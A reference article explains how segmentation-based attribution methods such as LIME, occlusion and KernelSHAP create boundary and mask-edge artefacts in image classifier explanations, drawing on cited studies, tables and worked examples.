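# Boundary and border artefacts in segmentation-based explanations of image classifiers

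## What is a segmentation-based explanation, and what counts as a boundary artefact?

A segmentation-based explanation of an image classifier divides an image into regions and scores each region for its contribution to the classifier's output. Most methods compute these scores by removing regions, for example by covering them with a flat colour, and recording how the output changes. A boundary artefact is a part of a score that comes from dividing and covering the image rather than from anything the classifier used in the original. These artefacts are concentrated where regions meet, because covering a region creates new edges there and a small shift in the boundary moves pixels from one region to another.

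An image classifier takes the colour values of all the pixels in a picture and returns a score for each class, usually a probability. For one picture in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the three highest scores from Google's Inception network were 0.32 for "electric guitar", 0.24 for "acoustic guitar" and 0.21 for "Labrador". The same region can raise the score for "Labrador" and lower the score for "electric guitar", so each class's score needs its own explanation.

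An attribution is the importance score that an explanation gives to a pixel or region for one prediction. It measures how much higher the class score is with the region than without it. The classifier needs a value for every pixel, so removing a region means choosing values to replace it. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey the field and conclude that attributions mean something only relative to such choices. They also warn against reading attributions as causal effects. Covering a bird in a photograph shows what the classifier computes for a picture with a covered bird, which may differ from what it would compute for a photograph of the same scene taken after the bird had flown off.

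Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, trace the idea of explaining a model by removing features to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike in every respect but one. They describe 26 explanation methods by three choices: how the method removes features, which output of the model it examines, and how it condenses the results into a score. Boundary artefacts arise because removing a region from an image breaks Mill's condition. Removal takes away the region's content but also adds a patch of something else, with an outline.

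### LIME step by step

The best-known segmentation-based method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes the image version as follows.

1. **Segment.** LIME splits the picture $x$ into $d$ segments, connected groups of pixels that it treats as units. By default it uses quickshift, an algorithm that groups pixels by similarity of colour and position; segments formed in this way are also known as superpixels. Garreau and Mardaoui observed about 60 per picture on average.
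2. **Draw binary vectors.** LIME draws $n$ vectors $z_1, \dots, z_n$, each with one entry per segment. A fair coin decides each entry: 1 keeps the segment, 0 removes it. The default is $n = 1000$.
3. **Fill.** Each vector defines a mask, the map of which pixels stay and which go, and LIME builds the matching copy of the picture. If pixel $u$ lies in segment $j$, its value in copy $i$ is $z_{ij}x_u + (1 - z_{ij})\bar{x}_u$, where $\bar{x}$ is the fill, the content that replaces removed pixels.
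4. **Query.** The classifier scores every copy for the class in question, which gives the numbers $y_1, \dots, y_n$.
5. **Weight.** Copies closer to the original count for more. If copy $i$ keeps $k_i$ of the $d$ segments, its weight is $\pi_i = \exp\left(-(1-\sqrt{k_i/d})^2 / 2\nu^2\right)$, with $\nu = 0.25$ by default.
6. **Fit.** LIME fits a linear surrogate model, a simple stand-in for the classifier that predicts the scores from the presence or absence of segments:

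$$\hat{\beta} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i \Big(y_i - \beta_0 - \sum_{j=1}^{d}\beta_j z_{ij}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{d}\beta_j^2$$

The coefficient $\beta_j$ is the attribution of segment $j$. The last term, with $\lambda = 1$ by default, penalises large coefficients (this is ridge regression), but it has little influence with a thousand copies and about sixty segments. The user normally sees the five segments with the largest positive coefficients. The 2016 paper instead selected a limited number of segments with the Lasso, another regression technique, and then fitted ordinary least squares to those.

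LIME fits its surrogate model mainly to the classifier's scores for heavily altered copies of the picture, although the word "local" in its name suggests small changes. Coin flips decide which segments to remove, so almost every copy loses about half of them, or some thirty out of sixty. Under the default formula, a copy with half its segments removed has a weight of about 0.50, and one with nine tenths removed still has about 0.02. Any reaction of the classifier to the seams between kept and removed segments therefore affects nearly every data point used to fit the surrogate.

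The coefficients have a simple reading when the weights are all nearly equal. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that $\beta_j$ then approaches twice the difference between the average score of copies that keep segment $j$ and the average score of all copies. Since half the copies keep the segment, this is the same as

$$\beta_j \approx \mathbb{E}[f(\text{copy}) \mid z_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f(\text{copy}) \mid z_j = 0],$$

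the average score with the segment minus the average score with its fill.

LIME's fill colour is easy to get wrong because the paper and the software differ. The 2016 paper describes removed segments as greyed out, but the software paints each one in its own mean colour unless the user specifies a colour. A comment in the code refers instead to the mean colour of the image, and the online documentation's entry for this setting reads only "TODO". Studies that report "LIME with default settings" will have used the segments' mean colours, while a study that followed the paper will have used grey.

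The choice of fill affects the attributions. For a classifier that multiplies each pixel value $x_u$ by a coefficient $c_u$ and adds up the products, Garreau and Mardaoui show that the attribution of segment $j$ is the sum of $c_u(x_u - \bar{x}_u)$ over its pixels, where $\bar{x}_u$ is the segment's mean colour, used as the fill. A segment of nearly uniform colour is close to its mean, so its attribution is near zero however large the coefficients are. Garreau and Mardaoui expect that, for classifiers in general, LIME can miss an important segment if the fill resembles it.

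### How other methods differ

One-at-a-time occlusion removes a single region and takes the drop in the class score as that region's attribution. The region can be a segment or a plain square. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) used a square window of 64 by 64 pixels, moved in steps of 8, as one of their baselines. Each altered image contains only one patch of fill. However, occlusion misses redundancy, because if either of two regions is enough for the prediction, removing one at a time leaves the score unchanged and both regions get an attribution of zero.

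KernelSHAP keeps LIME's segments, binary vectors and linear fit but changes the weights to favour copies that keep almost all the segments or almost none, so that the coefficients estimate Shapley values. In cooperative game theory, these values divide a joint payoff among players. A segment's Shapley value is its average contribution to the score over all the orders in which the segments could be restored to a completely filled picture. The values add up to the difference between the scores of the original and the completely filled picture. The *Kernel Shap* page in the documentation of Xplique, an open-source explanation library, presents the method as a variant of LIME and gives quickshift as the default segmentation.

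RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) does without segments. Petsiuk and colleagues draw random grids of 7 by 7 zeros and ones, enlarge them to the size of the picture by smooth interpolation, shift them by a random offset, and multiply the picture by the result, so that the removed areas fade to black. The attribution of pixel $u$ is

$$S(u) \approx \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x \odot M_i)\,M_i(u),$$

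where $M_i$ is the $i$-th mask and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. In words, it is the average class score over the masks that leave the pixel visible. They used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another. The smooth enlargement was deliberate, since it keeps sharp edges out of the masked pictures, and they criticised LIME's reliance on superpixels, which may not coincide with the regions that matter.

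Region scoring of gradient attributions adds up pixel attributions within each segment, without removing any segments. A gradient measures how strongly the class score responds to a tiny change in each pixel. The method of integrated gradients averages these responses along a straight path between a reference picture and the original, then multiplies each pixel's average by its difference from the reference. Garreau and Mardaoui found that the segment sums resemble LIME's coefficients when the classifier is smooth. They compared the top five segments from each method, dividing the number of shared segments by the number on either list. This overlap was 0.99 for a network with a single hidden layer and 0.35 for InceptionV3, a much deeper network from the mid-2010s, against about 0.05 for a random choice. The method uses no random cut-outs, but the scores still depend on the partition because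 it determines which pixels are summed together. If the reference is the picture of segment means, it also has its own edges along the segment boundaries.

### A definition by counterfactual

All these attributions depend on the classifier, the image, a partition of the image, and a fill or reference. Only the classifier and the image determine the prediction being explained. A boundary artefact can therefore be defined as importance at or near a boundary that would change if the fill or the partition changed while the classifier and the image stayed the same. This includes scores that are too low or too high. It also includes missingness bias, the change in the output that imitating removal causes by itself.

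When the partition changes, the old segments no longer exist, so applying the definition requires comparing the scores of a fixed set of pixels. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, treat segmentation as part of the explanation method because a new segmentation changes the explanation problem, including the number of coefficients the surrogate model has to estimate. Scores also vary between runs because of sampling noise. In their experiments on scanned documents, repeated LIME runs with the same picture, classifier and quickshift segments produced rankings with an average rank correlation of only 0.43, where 1 means identical rankings. A difference between two fills therefore means little unless it exceeds the difference between two runs with the same fill.

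Explanations that use different fills can agree and still share an artefact. Black and dark grey, for example, produce much the same edge against a bright background. Disagreement between fills does not prove that there is an artefact either, because a fill that leaves the evidence in place cannot measure that evidence. If a classifier relies on the blue of the sky, painting the sky in its own mean blue will make the sky seem unimportant, while painting it black will make it seem very important. The counterfactual test is informative only across fills that remove the content in question.

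### A bird against the sky

In an invented example, a classifier returns a score of 0.90 for "bird" on a photograph of a dark bird with spread wings against an even blue sky. One segment covers the bird except for the tip of its left wing. The wing tip lies in a second segment that is otherwise sky, and the remaining segments contain only sky. An explanation highlights the sky close to the bird. Four mechanisms can produce this result, and the appropriate response depends on which one is responsible.

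One source of boundary artefacts is the mask edge, the line where kept pixels meet the fill. Suppose the classifier makes no use of the sky, and the explanation method paints the patch of sky beside the right wing black. This creates an edge where the photograph had none. The hard black shape touching the wing lowers the classifier's score by 0.30, to 0.60, so occlusion attributes 0.30 to an empty patch of sky. If the fill is the patch's own mean blue instead, the edge almost disappears, and so does most of the 0.30.

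The outline of a removed region can also carry information about the class, which is known as mask-shape leakage. If the segment covering a bird is filled with grey, a grey silhouette of the bird remains. If the score then falls only from 0.90 to 0.70, the explanation assigns the bird 0.20, although the classifier may have depended on it entirely. Petsiuk and colleagues describe a similar problem when pixels are restored to a blank canvas, where the classifier may predict a balloon if the restored area is oval.

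The leak can also raise the score of the surrounding sky in LIME's random copies. A greyed-out bird blends in when the sky next to it is grey too, but its outline shows when that sky is kept, so the surrogate model attributes the outline's effect on the score to the sky. Any other flat colour would also leave a silhouette. LIME's default mean colours hide it even less, because a picture with every segment removed still shows a dark bird shape on blue. Square regions that ignore the bird's contour would not reveal its shape in this way.

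Even with a perfect fill, the placement of segment boundaries affects how credit is divided. The segment with the wing tip is a straddling segment, which means it contains both object and background pixels. It has a single coefficient, and the display colours all of it evenly, so a few pixels of feather can highlight a large area of sky. Garreau and Mardaoui calculate the size of this effect for an idealised detector that returns 1 when every pixel of a certain shape is bright and 0 otherwise. With black fill and nearly equal weights, a shape inside one segment gives that segment a coefficient of about 1. A shape spread over $p$ segments gives each of them about $1/2^{p-1}$, because a copy scores 1 only if the coin flips have also kept the other $p-1$ segments. Two segments therefore get about one half each, even if one of them holds only a sliver of the shape. If the classifier responds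 only to the whole bird, the mostly empty segment will score as high as the one with the body. Moving the boundary a few pixels outwards would put the wing tip in the body's segment, and the mostly empty segment's score would drop to zero.

The remaining possibility is that the explanation is right. A classifier may recognise birds by the contrast between a dark wing and a bright background, in which case the evidence lies on both sides of the contour. It may also have learned that photographs with plenty of blue sky tend to show birds. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to rely on the background in this way, using 20 pictures of wolves and huskies in which every wolf stood in front of snow and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and LIME's explanations correctly highlighted the snow.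 Before seeing the explanations, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible feature. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Someone who assumed that importance outside the animal must be an artefact would have missed the classifier's reliance on snow.

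## How does removing a region create edges that the classifier reacts to?

In the bird example, painting an empty patch of sky black lowered the class score by 0.30, although the classifier did not use the sky. Many image classifiers are prone to this because their early layers compute differences between neighbouring pixels, and a flat fill creates large differences along its border with the rest of the picture.

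### A difference filter at a mask edge

A convolutional network, the dominant type of image classifier in the 2010s, begins by sliding small grids of numbers, called filters, across the picture. At each position it multiplies the pixels under the filter by the filter's numbers and adds up the products. The simplest filter for vertical edges consists of the two numbers −1 and 1, so its output is the right pixel minus the left one. Brightness usually runs from 0 for black to 255 for white. On a row of even sky with a brightness of 120, the output is 120 − 120 = 0 everywhere. If an explanation method blacks out the right half of the row, the output becomes 0 − 120 = −120 where the sky meets the black area and stays at 0 on either side, so the filter responds only to the edge created by the removal.

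The size of the response depends on the fill. A grey of 110 reduces it from 120 to 10, and the sky's own mean colour reduces it to zero. A gradual fade to black over 20 pixels gives a response of 6 at each of 20 positions, but a filter that compares pixels 20 positions apart still gives the full 120, so the edge remains at that larger scale.

Real filters are larger. The first layer of ResNet-50, a 2015 convolutional network used in most of the experiments below, has 64 filters of 7 by 7 pixels. Such a filter straddles a straight mask edge at six neighbouring positions, where its outputs mix kept pixels with fill. The next layers combine neighbouring outputs, which carries the mixture further into the kept area. A mask edge therefore adds a feature that was not in the photograph and distorts some of the real detail beside it.

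Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, looked for this effect inside ResNet-50. They set a central square of a dog photograph to zero in every layer and plotted some of the outputs from the first block of layers. The outputs were unusually high along the top of the square. They hypothesise that the abrupt step to zero triggers the edge-sensitive filters. The line of high outputs disappeared when they padded the square's rim with averages of the neighbouring pixels, a step in their own removal technique, layer masking.

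### How much new edge does a mask create?

The amount of new edge depends on how scattered the removed area is. A 224 × 224 pixel image, a common input size, divides into a 14 × 14 grid of squares, each 16 pixels wide. Neighbouring squares share 364 sides, with a total length of 5,824 pixels. A shared side becomes a mask edge when the explanation method removes one of the two squares and keeps the other. If each square is independently removed with probability one half, this happens to half of the shared sides on average. The average masked image therefore contains 2,912 pixels of new edge, 13 times the width of the image.

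Squares of 32 pixels have only 84 shared sides, which gives 1,344 pixels of new edge on average. Removing the left half of the picture in one piece creates just 224. All three masks remove half the pixels, at least on average. In general, for a picture of width $W$, squares of side $s$ and a probability $q$ of keeping each square,

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{edge length}] = 4q(1-q)\,W\left(\frac{W}{s}-1\right).$$

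LIME's roughly sixty segments would produce about 1,500 pixels of new edge if they were equal squares, and the ragged outlines of real superpixels tend to add more. One-at-a-time occlusion creates far less in each copy, since a square 16 pixels wide has a perimeter of 64 pixels when it lies away from the image border.

### From edge length to attributions

A simplified model suggests that LIME need not suffer much more from mask edges than occlusion does, even though LIME's copies contain many more of them. The model is this reference's own and serves only to work out how an edge penalty would affect different kinds of attribution.

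Suppose that every pixel of mask edge lowers the class score by the same amount $g$. Segments $i$ and $j$ share a boundary of length $L$, and $z_i$ and $z_j$ are 1 for a kept segment and 0 for a removed one. The boundary then contributes

$$-gL\,|z_i - z_j|$$

to the score, which is $-gL$ if exactly one of the two segments is present and zero otherwise. Suppose also that the explanation method keeps each segment independently with probability $q$. When segment $i$ is present, the edge appears if $j$ is absent, with probability $1-q$. When $i$ is absent, the edge appears if $j$ is present, with probability $q$. The linear coefficient on $z_i$ is the difference between the two average contributions:

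$$-gL(1-q) + gLq = gL(2q-1).$$

At $q = 1/2$, the value LIME uses, the coefficient is zero because keeping a segment is as likely to create an edge with its neighbour as to prevent one. LIME's default weights slightly favour copies that keep more segments. With sixty segments, this has about the same effect as raising $q$ to 0.51, so roughly 3 per cent of $gL$ remains.

One-at-a-time occlusion corresponds to $q = 1$, because all the other segments stay in place. The coefficient reaches its maximum of $gL$ for each neighbour, so an empty 16-pixel square in the middle of the sky receives an attribution of $64g$. Restoring a single segment to a completely filled picture corresponds to $q = 0$ and gives $-gL$ for each neighbour.

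The edge term also cancels in Shapley values, because $i$ is equally likely to return to the filled picture before or after $j$. If $i$ returns first, it creates the edge and is credited with $-gL$. If it returns after $j$, it removes the edge and is credited with $+gL$.

The cancellation holds only on average over many copies. With 16-pixel squares, the total edge length has a standard deviation of about 150 pixels across random copies. In a LIME run with 1,000 copies, this variation alone adds a random error of about $10g$ to each coefficient. This is less than the $64g$ from occlusion, but it can still hide the effect of a weak segment.

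### Where contrast and saturation break the model

The cancellation at $q = 1/2$ requires an edge to do the same damage whichever of the two segments remains. Real edges differ in contrast. Let the loss per pixel of edge be $a_i$ if $i$ is the segment that remains and $a_j$ if $j$ remains. The coefficient on $z_i$ then becomes $L(q a_j - (1-q)a_i)$, which at $q = 1/2$ is

$$\frac{L(a_j - a_i)}{2}.$$

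The Shapley value of the edge term is the same. For example, suppose a dark wing with a brightness of 40 borders sky with a brightness of 200, and let the loss be $c$ times the contrast with the fill. With black fill, the sky makes an edge of strength 200 and the wing makes one of 40, so the wing's coefficient rises by $80c$ for each pixel of shared boundary and the sky's falls by the same amount. White fill reverses the effect, because the contrast is then 55 for the sky and 215 for the wing, so the wing's coefficient falls by $80c$ and the sky's rises by $80c$. Such unequal pairs are common because superpixel algorithms tend to place boundaries where the colour changes. The calculation leaves out the edge that the photograph already has between wing and sky, which may itself be evidence for the classifier.

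Filling each segment with its own mean colour brings $a_i$ and $a_j$ close to zero in even areas, but it can also leave the evidence in place. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compares eight ways of colouring removed segments by measuring how far the probability of the top class moves as more segments are removed. Mean colours hid less from the classifier than any single colour did, and the gap widened when the image was split into more segments, since smaller segments are more uniform. A random colour for each segment worked about as well as a single colour.

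The model also wrongly lets the penalty grow with edge length without limit. If $g$ were 0.001, one occluded square with 64 pixels of edge would lower the score by 0.064, but the 2,912 pixels of edge in an average random copy would lower it by 2.9, which is impossible for a probability. In practice the score saturates. Once the edges have pushed it close to zero, restoring one segment hardly changes it, even if that segment contains the classifier's main evidence. LIME's coefficients then shrink towards zero, and sampling noise can decide their ranking. The coefficients can therefore be wrong even though edges contribute little to them in the simplified model.

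Researchers can also fit a surrogate model to the logit, the class score before the network converts it to a probability. Unlike a probability, the logit can be negative, but the layers that produce it can saturate too.

The model also does not account for how the edges are arranged. A grid of black squares may lower the score for "bird" but raise the score for a class whose pictures contain such grids, making $g$ negative for that class.

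### Mazes and crossword puzzles

Classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, can predict such classes. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) removed parts of 10,000 ImageNet validation pictures and recorded the predictions of two networks of similar size, ResNet-50 (26 million parameters) and the vision transformer ViT-S (22 million).

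A vision transformer divides the image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each one into a token, a list of numbers that includes the square's position. The later layers let each token draw on all the others and accept any number of tokens. Dropping a token after the first step therefore removes its square without putting anything in its place. A convolutional network needs a complete grid of pixels, so for ResNet-50 Jain and colleagues painted the squares black. They removed squares in random order, in order of saliency (a rough measure of relevance taken from a ResNet-50's gradients) and in reverse order of saliency.

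As more squares were blacked out, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few classes unrelated to the images. With half the squares removed at random, "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton" were among its most frequent predictions. For one photograph of a flatworm, it predicted "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" and "cliff dwelling" under different masks. ViT-S predicted either "flatworm" or "sea slug" for the same photograph, and its predictions over the whole collection remained spread almost evenly across the classes.

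Two further measurements count against the drift being a reasonable response to missing evidence. ResNet-50 changed its predictions quickly even when the least salient squares were blacked out first, which should have left most of the evidence intact. Jain and colleagues also measured how close each new prediction was to the original one in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. By the time a quarter of the picture was black, ResNet-50's new predictions were largely unrelated to the old ones, whereas when ViT-S changed its prediction, the new class was usually a related one.

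Replacing black with the dataset's mean colour, a random colour for each picture or a random colour for each pixel gave similar results. Blurring the removed squares reduced the bias in ResNet-50 without eliminating it, but the researchers could still roughly tell the class of a completely blurred picture by eye. ResNet-18, InceptionV3 and VGG-16, which are also convolutional, behaved much like ResNet-50, as did a ResNet-50 trained to resist small adversarial changes.

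Jain and colleagues also varied the size of the squares from 14 to 56 pixels. ResNet-50 showed the bias at every size, but less of it for very large squares. Edge length could explain this difference, since larger squares create less new edge. With half the picture removed at random, 14-pixel squares create 3,360 pixels of new edge on average, and 56-pixel squares create only 672. But larger squares also leave larger intact areas, so this doesn't prove that edge length was the cause.

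Removing even one compact region can change unrelated predictions. Jain and colleagues removed the people from 21,634 MS-COCO photographs of everyday scenes and compared the other objects that each network listed before and after. Blacking out the people changed ResNet-50's list more than dropping the corresponding tokens changed ViT-S's.

### What happens to LIME's explanations

Jain and colleagues then ran LIME on both networks with 1,000 altered copies per picture, fitting the surrogate model to the logit. For ResNet-50, they repeated the run with eight fill colours, made by setting red, green and blue each to its minimum or maximum. For each of the 28 pairs of colours, they measured the overlap between the two lists of highest-scoring squares. The lists agreed hardly more than random lists would. Opposite contrast effects under dark and bright fills, as in the example of the wing, could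 explain some of this disagreement, but the experiment did not test that explanation. The explanations of ViT-S agreed perfectly, but only because dropping tokens involves no fill colour, so this agreement is not evidence that they were right.

Jain and colleagues used a form of deletion test to check whether the explanations reflected the classifier's behaviour. They removed the $k$ highest-ranked squares and counted how many pictures kept their original prediction. If an explanation is good, this count should fall quickly as $k$ grows. They tested each network with four rankings: its own, one from a network of the same design with a different random start, one from the other design, and a random one.

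For ViT-S, its own explanation changed the most predictions, followed by its twin's explanation, while ResNet-50's explanation and the random ranking had little effect. For ResNet-50, all four rankings, including the random one, changed about the same number of predictions. Jain and colleagues conclude that the bias from removing squares influenced the predictions more than the importance of the squares removed. They found the same for another explanation method, which searches directly for the smallest mask that lowers the class score.

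The random ranking may have done so well because its squares create more mask edge. Twenty squares chosen at random from the grid of 196 create about 1,070 pixels of edge, while twenty squares in a compact 4-by-5 block, which a good explanation might highlight on an animal, create only 288. If a network is sensitive to mask edges, the almost 800 extra pixels of edge can compensate for the random ranking's poor choice of squares. A deletion test on such a network therefore measures both how important the removed squares are and how scattered they are.

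Jain and colleagues repeated both parts of the study with superpixels from SLIC, an algorithm that groups nearby pixels of similar colour into segments of roughly equal size. They selected pictures with more than 130 superpixels and removed 50 superpixels from each. ResNet-50 was again strongly affected. Dropping tokens again largely protected ViT-S, even though it removed more of the picture, because every token that a removed superpixel touched was dropped. In the deletion test, removing superpixels in random order quickly changed ResNet-50's predictions, and the rankings were harder to tell apart for ResNet-50 than for ViT-S. Removing random superpixels also harmed ViT-S more than removing random squares had, which Jain and colleagues attributed to the superpixels' larger average size.

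### Architecture or training?

ResNet-50 and ViT-S differed both in design and in how the researchers removed squares, so comparing them could not separate the two effects. The researchers also tested ViT-S with black squares. With these, ViT-S did much better than ResNet-50 on all three measures of bias, though not as well as it did with dropped tokens. A large part of the advantage therefore came from the transformer itself.

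Jain and colleagues also retrained both networks on pictures with half the squares removed at random. The retrained ResNet-50 kept its predictions with many more squares blacked out, and the deletion test could now distinguish its own explanation from the others. Retraining hardly changed the results for ViT-S with dropped tokens. Retraining removes much of the problem for convolutional networks, but an explanation of the retrained network may not be valid for the original, which is usually the one people want to understand.

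In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) found a similar difference between two published versions of ResNet-50. The versions have the same layers, but the newer one was trained with a 2021 recipe that altered the training pictures much more heavily. When segments were covered in a flat colour, the standard version soon lost confidence in the original class. The newer one kept predicting it even with most of the picture covered, because it had learned to ignore uninformative patches of constant colour. A copy that looks badly damaged to a person may therefore affect two classifiers of the same design very differently.

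Blücher and colleagues also recorded the average probability of the original class as they removed random segments, and calculated how much this average changed when they varied one choice at a time. The typical spread was 0.188 for the type of fill, 0.074 for the number of segments, 0.055 for the classifier and 0.037 for the shape of the segments. Flat fills did better with a few large segments than with many small ones, which again agrees with the edge lengths.

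The standard network's confidence also fell steeply when Blücher and colleagues filled the segments with real image content, taken from a random training photograph. They attribute the drop to the contradiction between the pasted and original content, but pasted patches also have seams, and the experiment did not separate the two effects.

### Squares compared with superpixels

The tendency to answer "maze" or "crossword puzzle" suggests that the layout of the edges matters as well as their length. Balasubramanian and Feizi tested this by cutting ImageNet pictures into about 200 segments in three ways: squares 16 pixels wide, SLIC superpixels and Quickshift superpixels, the type LIME uses by default. They removed growing numbers of segments and plotted ResNet-50's accuracy against the fraction removed. They summarised the result as the area under this curve, which would equal the network's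 accuracy on complete pictures if removal did no damage.

The table gives Balasubramanian and Feizi's areas for a standard ResNet-50 and for one trained with augmentation (random alterations of the training pictures, including grey regions). "Salient first" means they removed the most relevant segments first, according to saliency maps from a separate dataset.

| Segments | Standard: black, random order | Standard: grey, random order | Standard: black, salient first | Augmented: black, random order | Augmented: black, salient first |
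|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-pixel squares | 0.181 | 0.240 | 0.340 | 0.651 | 0.612 |
| SLIC | 0.347 | 0.418 | 0.200 | 0.498 | 0.289 |
| Quickshift | 0.395 | 0.463 | 0.124 | 0.534 | 0.162 |

For the standard network with black fill and random order, using superpixels instead of squares roughly doubled the area. Edge length is unlikely to explain this for SLIC, because its segments are similar in number and size to the squares but have rougher outlines. The regular grid of the squares is a more plausible cause.

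In the row for squares, the standard network did better when the most relevant squares were removed first (0.340) than when squares were removed in random order (0.181). Both orders remove the same number of pixels at every step because all the squares are the same size. If lost evidence were the main problem, the network would have done worse with the relevant squares removed first. Balasubramanian and Feizi explain that the relevant squares lie next to each other and form one black area, whereas random squares resemble a maze or a crossword puzzle.

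With superpixels, removing the relevant segments first does more damage, as expected. But part of this difference arises because Balasubramanian and Feizi ranked segments by the sum of their pixels' saliency. Large segments therefore tend to be removed early, when the same fraction of segments covers more of the image.

In the augmented network, the anomaly for squares disappears, and removing the relevant squares first does slightly more damage than removing squares at random. Squares also become the least harmful segment type under black fill. With grey fill and random order, the augmented network's areas were 0.723 for squares, 0.687 for SLIC and 0.708 for Quickshift, so the type of segment hardly mattered. The advantage of superpixels over squares therefore depends on the classifier. Low sensitivity to grey patches also does not rule out other artefacts. In a separate test that broke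 up the removed shape, Balasubramanian and Feizi found that the augmented network could still use the shape's outline for some classes.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies show that transformers and models trained on captions also react to the way explanation methods remove content. In *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) asked whether the confidence of four classifiers remains calibrated on altered pictures. A calibrated classifier is right in 80 per cent of the cases where it gives a probability of 0.8. The four were two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet121, a vision transformer, and SigLIP, a 2023 model that was trained to match pictures with text and can classify pictures from class names.

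The first two columns of numbers below show the largest calibration error that Decker and colleagues found at any level of removal. The other two show LIME's average sensitivity, which is how much its explanations change when the picture changes very slightly. Lower values are better in all four columns. "Zeros" means black, or the mean colour of the training pictures if the software has already centred the pixel values.

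| Classifier | Calibration error, zeros | Calibration error, blur | LIME sensitivity, zeros | LIME sensitivity, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.418 | 0.416 | 1.349 | 1.321 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.377 | 0.071 | 1.174 | 1.224 |
| Vision transformer | 0.262 | 0.037 | 1.498 | 1.399 |
| SigLIP | 0.201 | 0.055 | 1.215 | 1.518 |

The transformer and SigLIP had smaller calibration errors than the convolutional networks when zeros replaced the removed content, but their errors were still substantial. Using blur instead reduced the error by 73 to 86 per cent for every classifier except ResNet-50, where it made almost no difference. Softer edges may partly explain the improvement, but blur also leaves some of the content in place. LIME was more sensitive for the transformer than for ResNet-50 with both fills, so lower calibration error did not bring more stable explanations.

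Distorted confidence accounts for part of this instability. Decker and colleagues rescaled each classifier's logits by a factor that depended on the fraction of the image removed. When the removed regions were filled with zeros, this lowered LIME's sensitivity by 12 to 23 per cent. Most of the instability remained, and sampling noise, which affects LIME on any classifier, may be one of the causes.

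Removing only a little of the picture does not reliably avoid the problem. For most of the image classifiers, the calibration error tended to grow with the fraction removed, but for ResNet-50 it was worst when little was missing. This matters for one-at-a-time occlusion, which uses only lightly altered pictures and, in the simplified model, includes the whole edge penalty in its scores.

In medical images, the same bias can be mistaken for a diagnosis. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, trained vision transformers on brain scans, chest X-rays and microscope images of breast tissue, then covered up to fifteen sixteenths of each image with black patches. They measured the bias by comparing how often the classifier predicted each class on the altered and original images. On the brain scans, the predictions shifted towards "healthy",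 even when the researchers left the central patches, where a tumour was most likely to be, uncovered. In one example, the classifier detected a tumour in the complete scan and in a copy that kept only some of the relevant patches. When the researchers covered irrelevant patches instead, it predicted "healthy", although the tumour was still visible.

These results qualify the earlier success with vision transformers, because black patches clearly biased a transformer here. Jain and colleagues had made the network ignore the removed patches, but Sridhar and colleagues often obtained a smaller bias by leaving the network unchanged and applying a linear correction to its class scores. The success of this simple correction suggests that much of the bias is a consistent shift towards certain classes. The experiment does not show how much of the shift comes from mask edges and how much from the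 black areas themselves, which resemble the dark background of a scan.

The effect on an explanation depends on the available classes. If a classifier labels a half-covered flatworm "crossword puzzle", anyone inspecting the altered copies would notice the error. If covering a patch of a brain scan changes the answer to "healthy", the change looks like the result of hiding a tumour, so an explanation may attribute the tumour to that patch when it lies elsewhere.

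## Can the outline of a removed region reveal the class?

Mask edges can lower a class score because they look unnatural, but they can also keep it high when they trace the removed object. If an explanation method paints only the sunglasses in a photograph of a face black, the reflections in the lenses disappear, but a black shape with two lobes and a bridge remains over the eyes. Many real sunglasses look much like this in photographs, so a classifier may still predict "sunglasses". This is the same mask-shape leakage as in the grey silhouette of the bird.

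### The broken-mask test

Balasubramanian and Feizi tried to separate the effect of a mask's shape from the other effects of covering an object. Covering an object removes its content and adds a new colour and a shape, and all three changes can affect the classifier's accuracy. They started with ImageNet pictures that ResNet-50 classified correctly and masks that trace the main objects. They measured the accuracy with the object covered, then cut the same mask into four quarters of 112 by 112 pixels, moved each quarter to the opposite corner of the picture, and measured the accuracy again.

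The broken mask covers as many pixels as the original, in the same colour, but its outline no longer resembles the object. If the object does not touch the border of the picture, even the length of mask edge stays the same, because the cuts end up along the border. However, breaking the mask also uncovers part or all of the object, so the difference in accuracy does not measure the leak by itself. For a removal method $r$, the reasoning amounts to

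$$A_{\text{broken}}(r) - A_{\text{object}}(r) \approx V - S(r),$$

where the two $A$ terms are the accuracies with each mask, $V$ is the accuracy gained by uncovering the object, and $S(r)$ is the accuracy that the outline contributed while the object was covered. $V$ should be about the same for every method that removes the content completely, so a smaller difference points to a larger leak.

In an invented example, moving the filled region raises accuracy from 40 to 70 per cent with grey fill and from 20 to 75 per cent with another method. The gains are 30 and 55 points, so the outline contributed 25 points more with grey. This comparison assumes that a fill colour disturbs the classifier equally in both positions, which is plausible but hard to verify.

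Balasubramanian and Feizi compared black fill, grey fill and their own method, layer masking, which hides the removed area from every layer of the network. Averaged over all classes, layer masking gave the lowest accuracy with the object covered and the highest with the broken mask. ResNet-50 therefore relied less on the shape of the mask with layer masking than with either fill colour.

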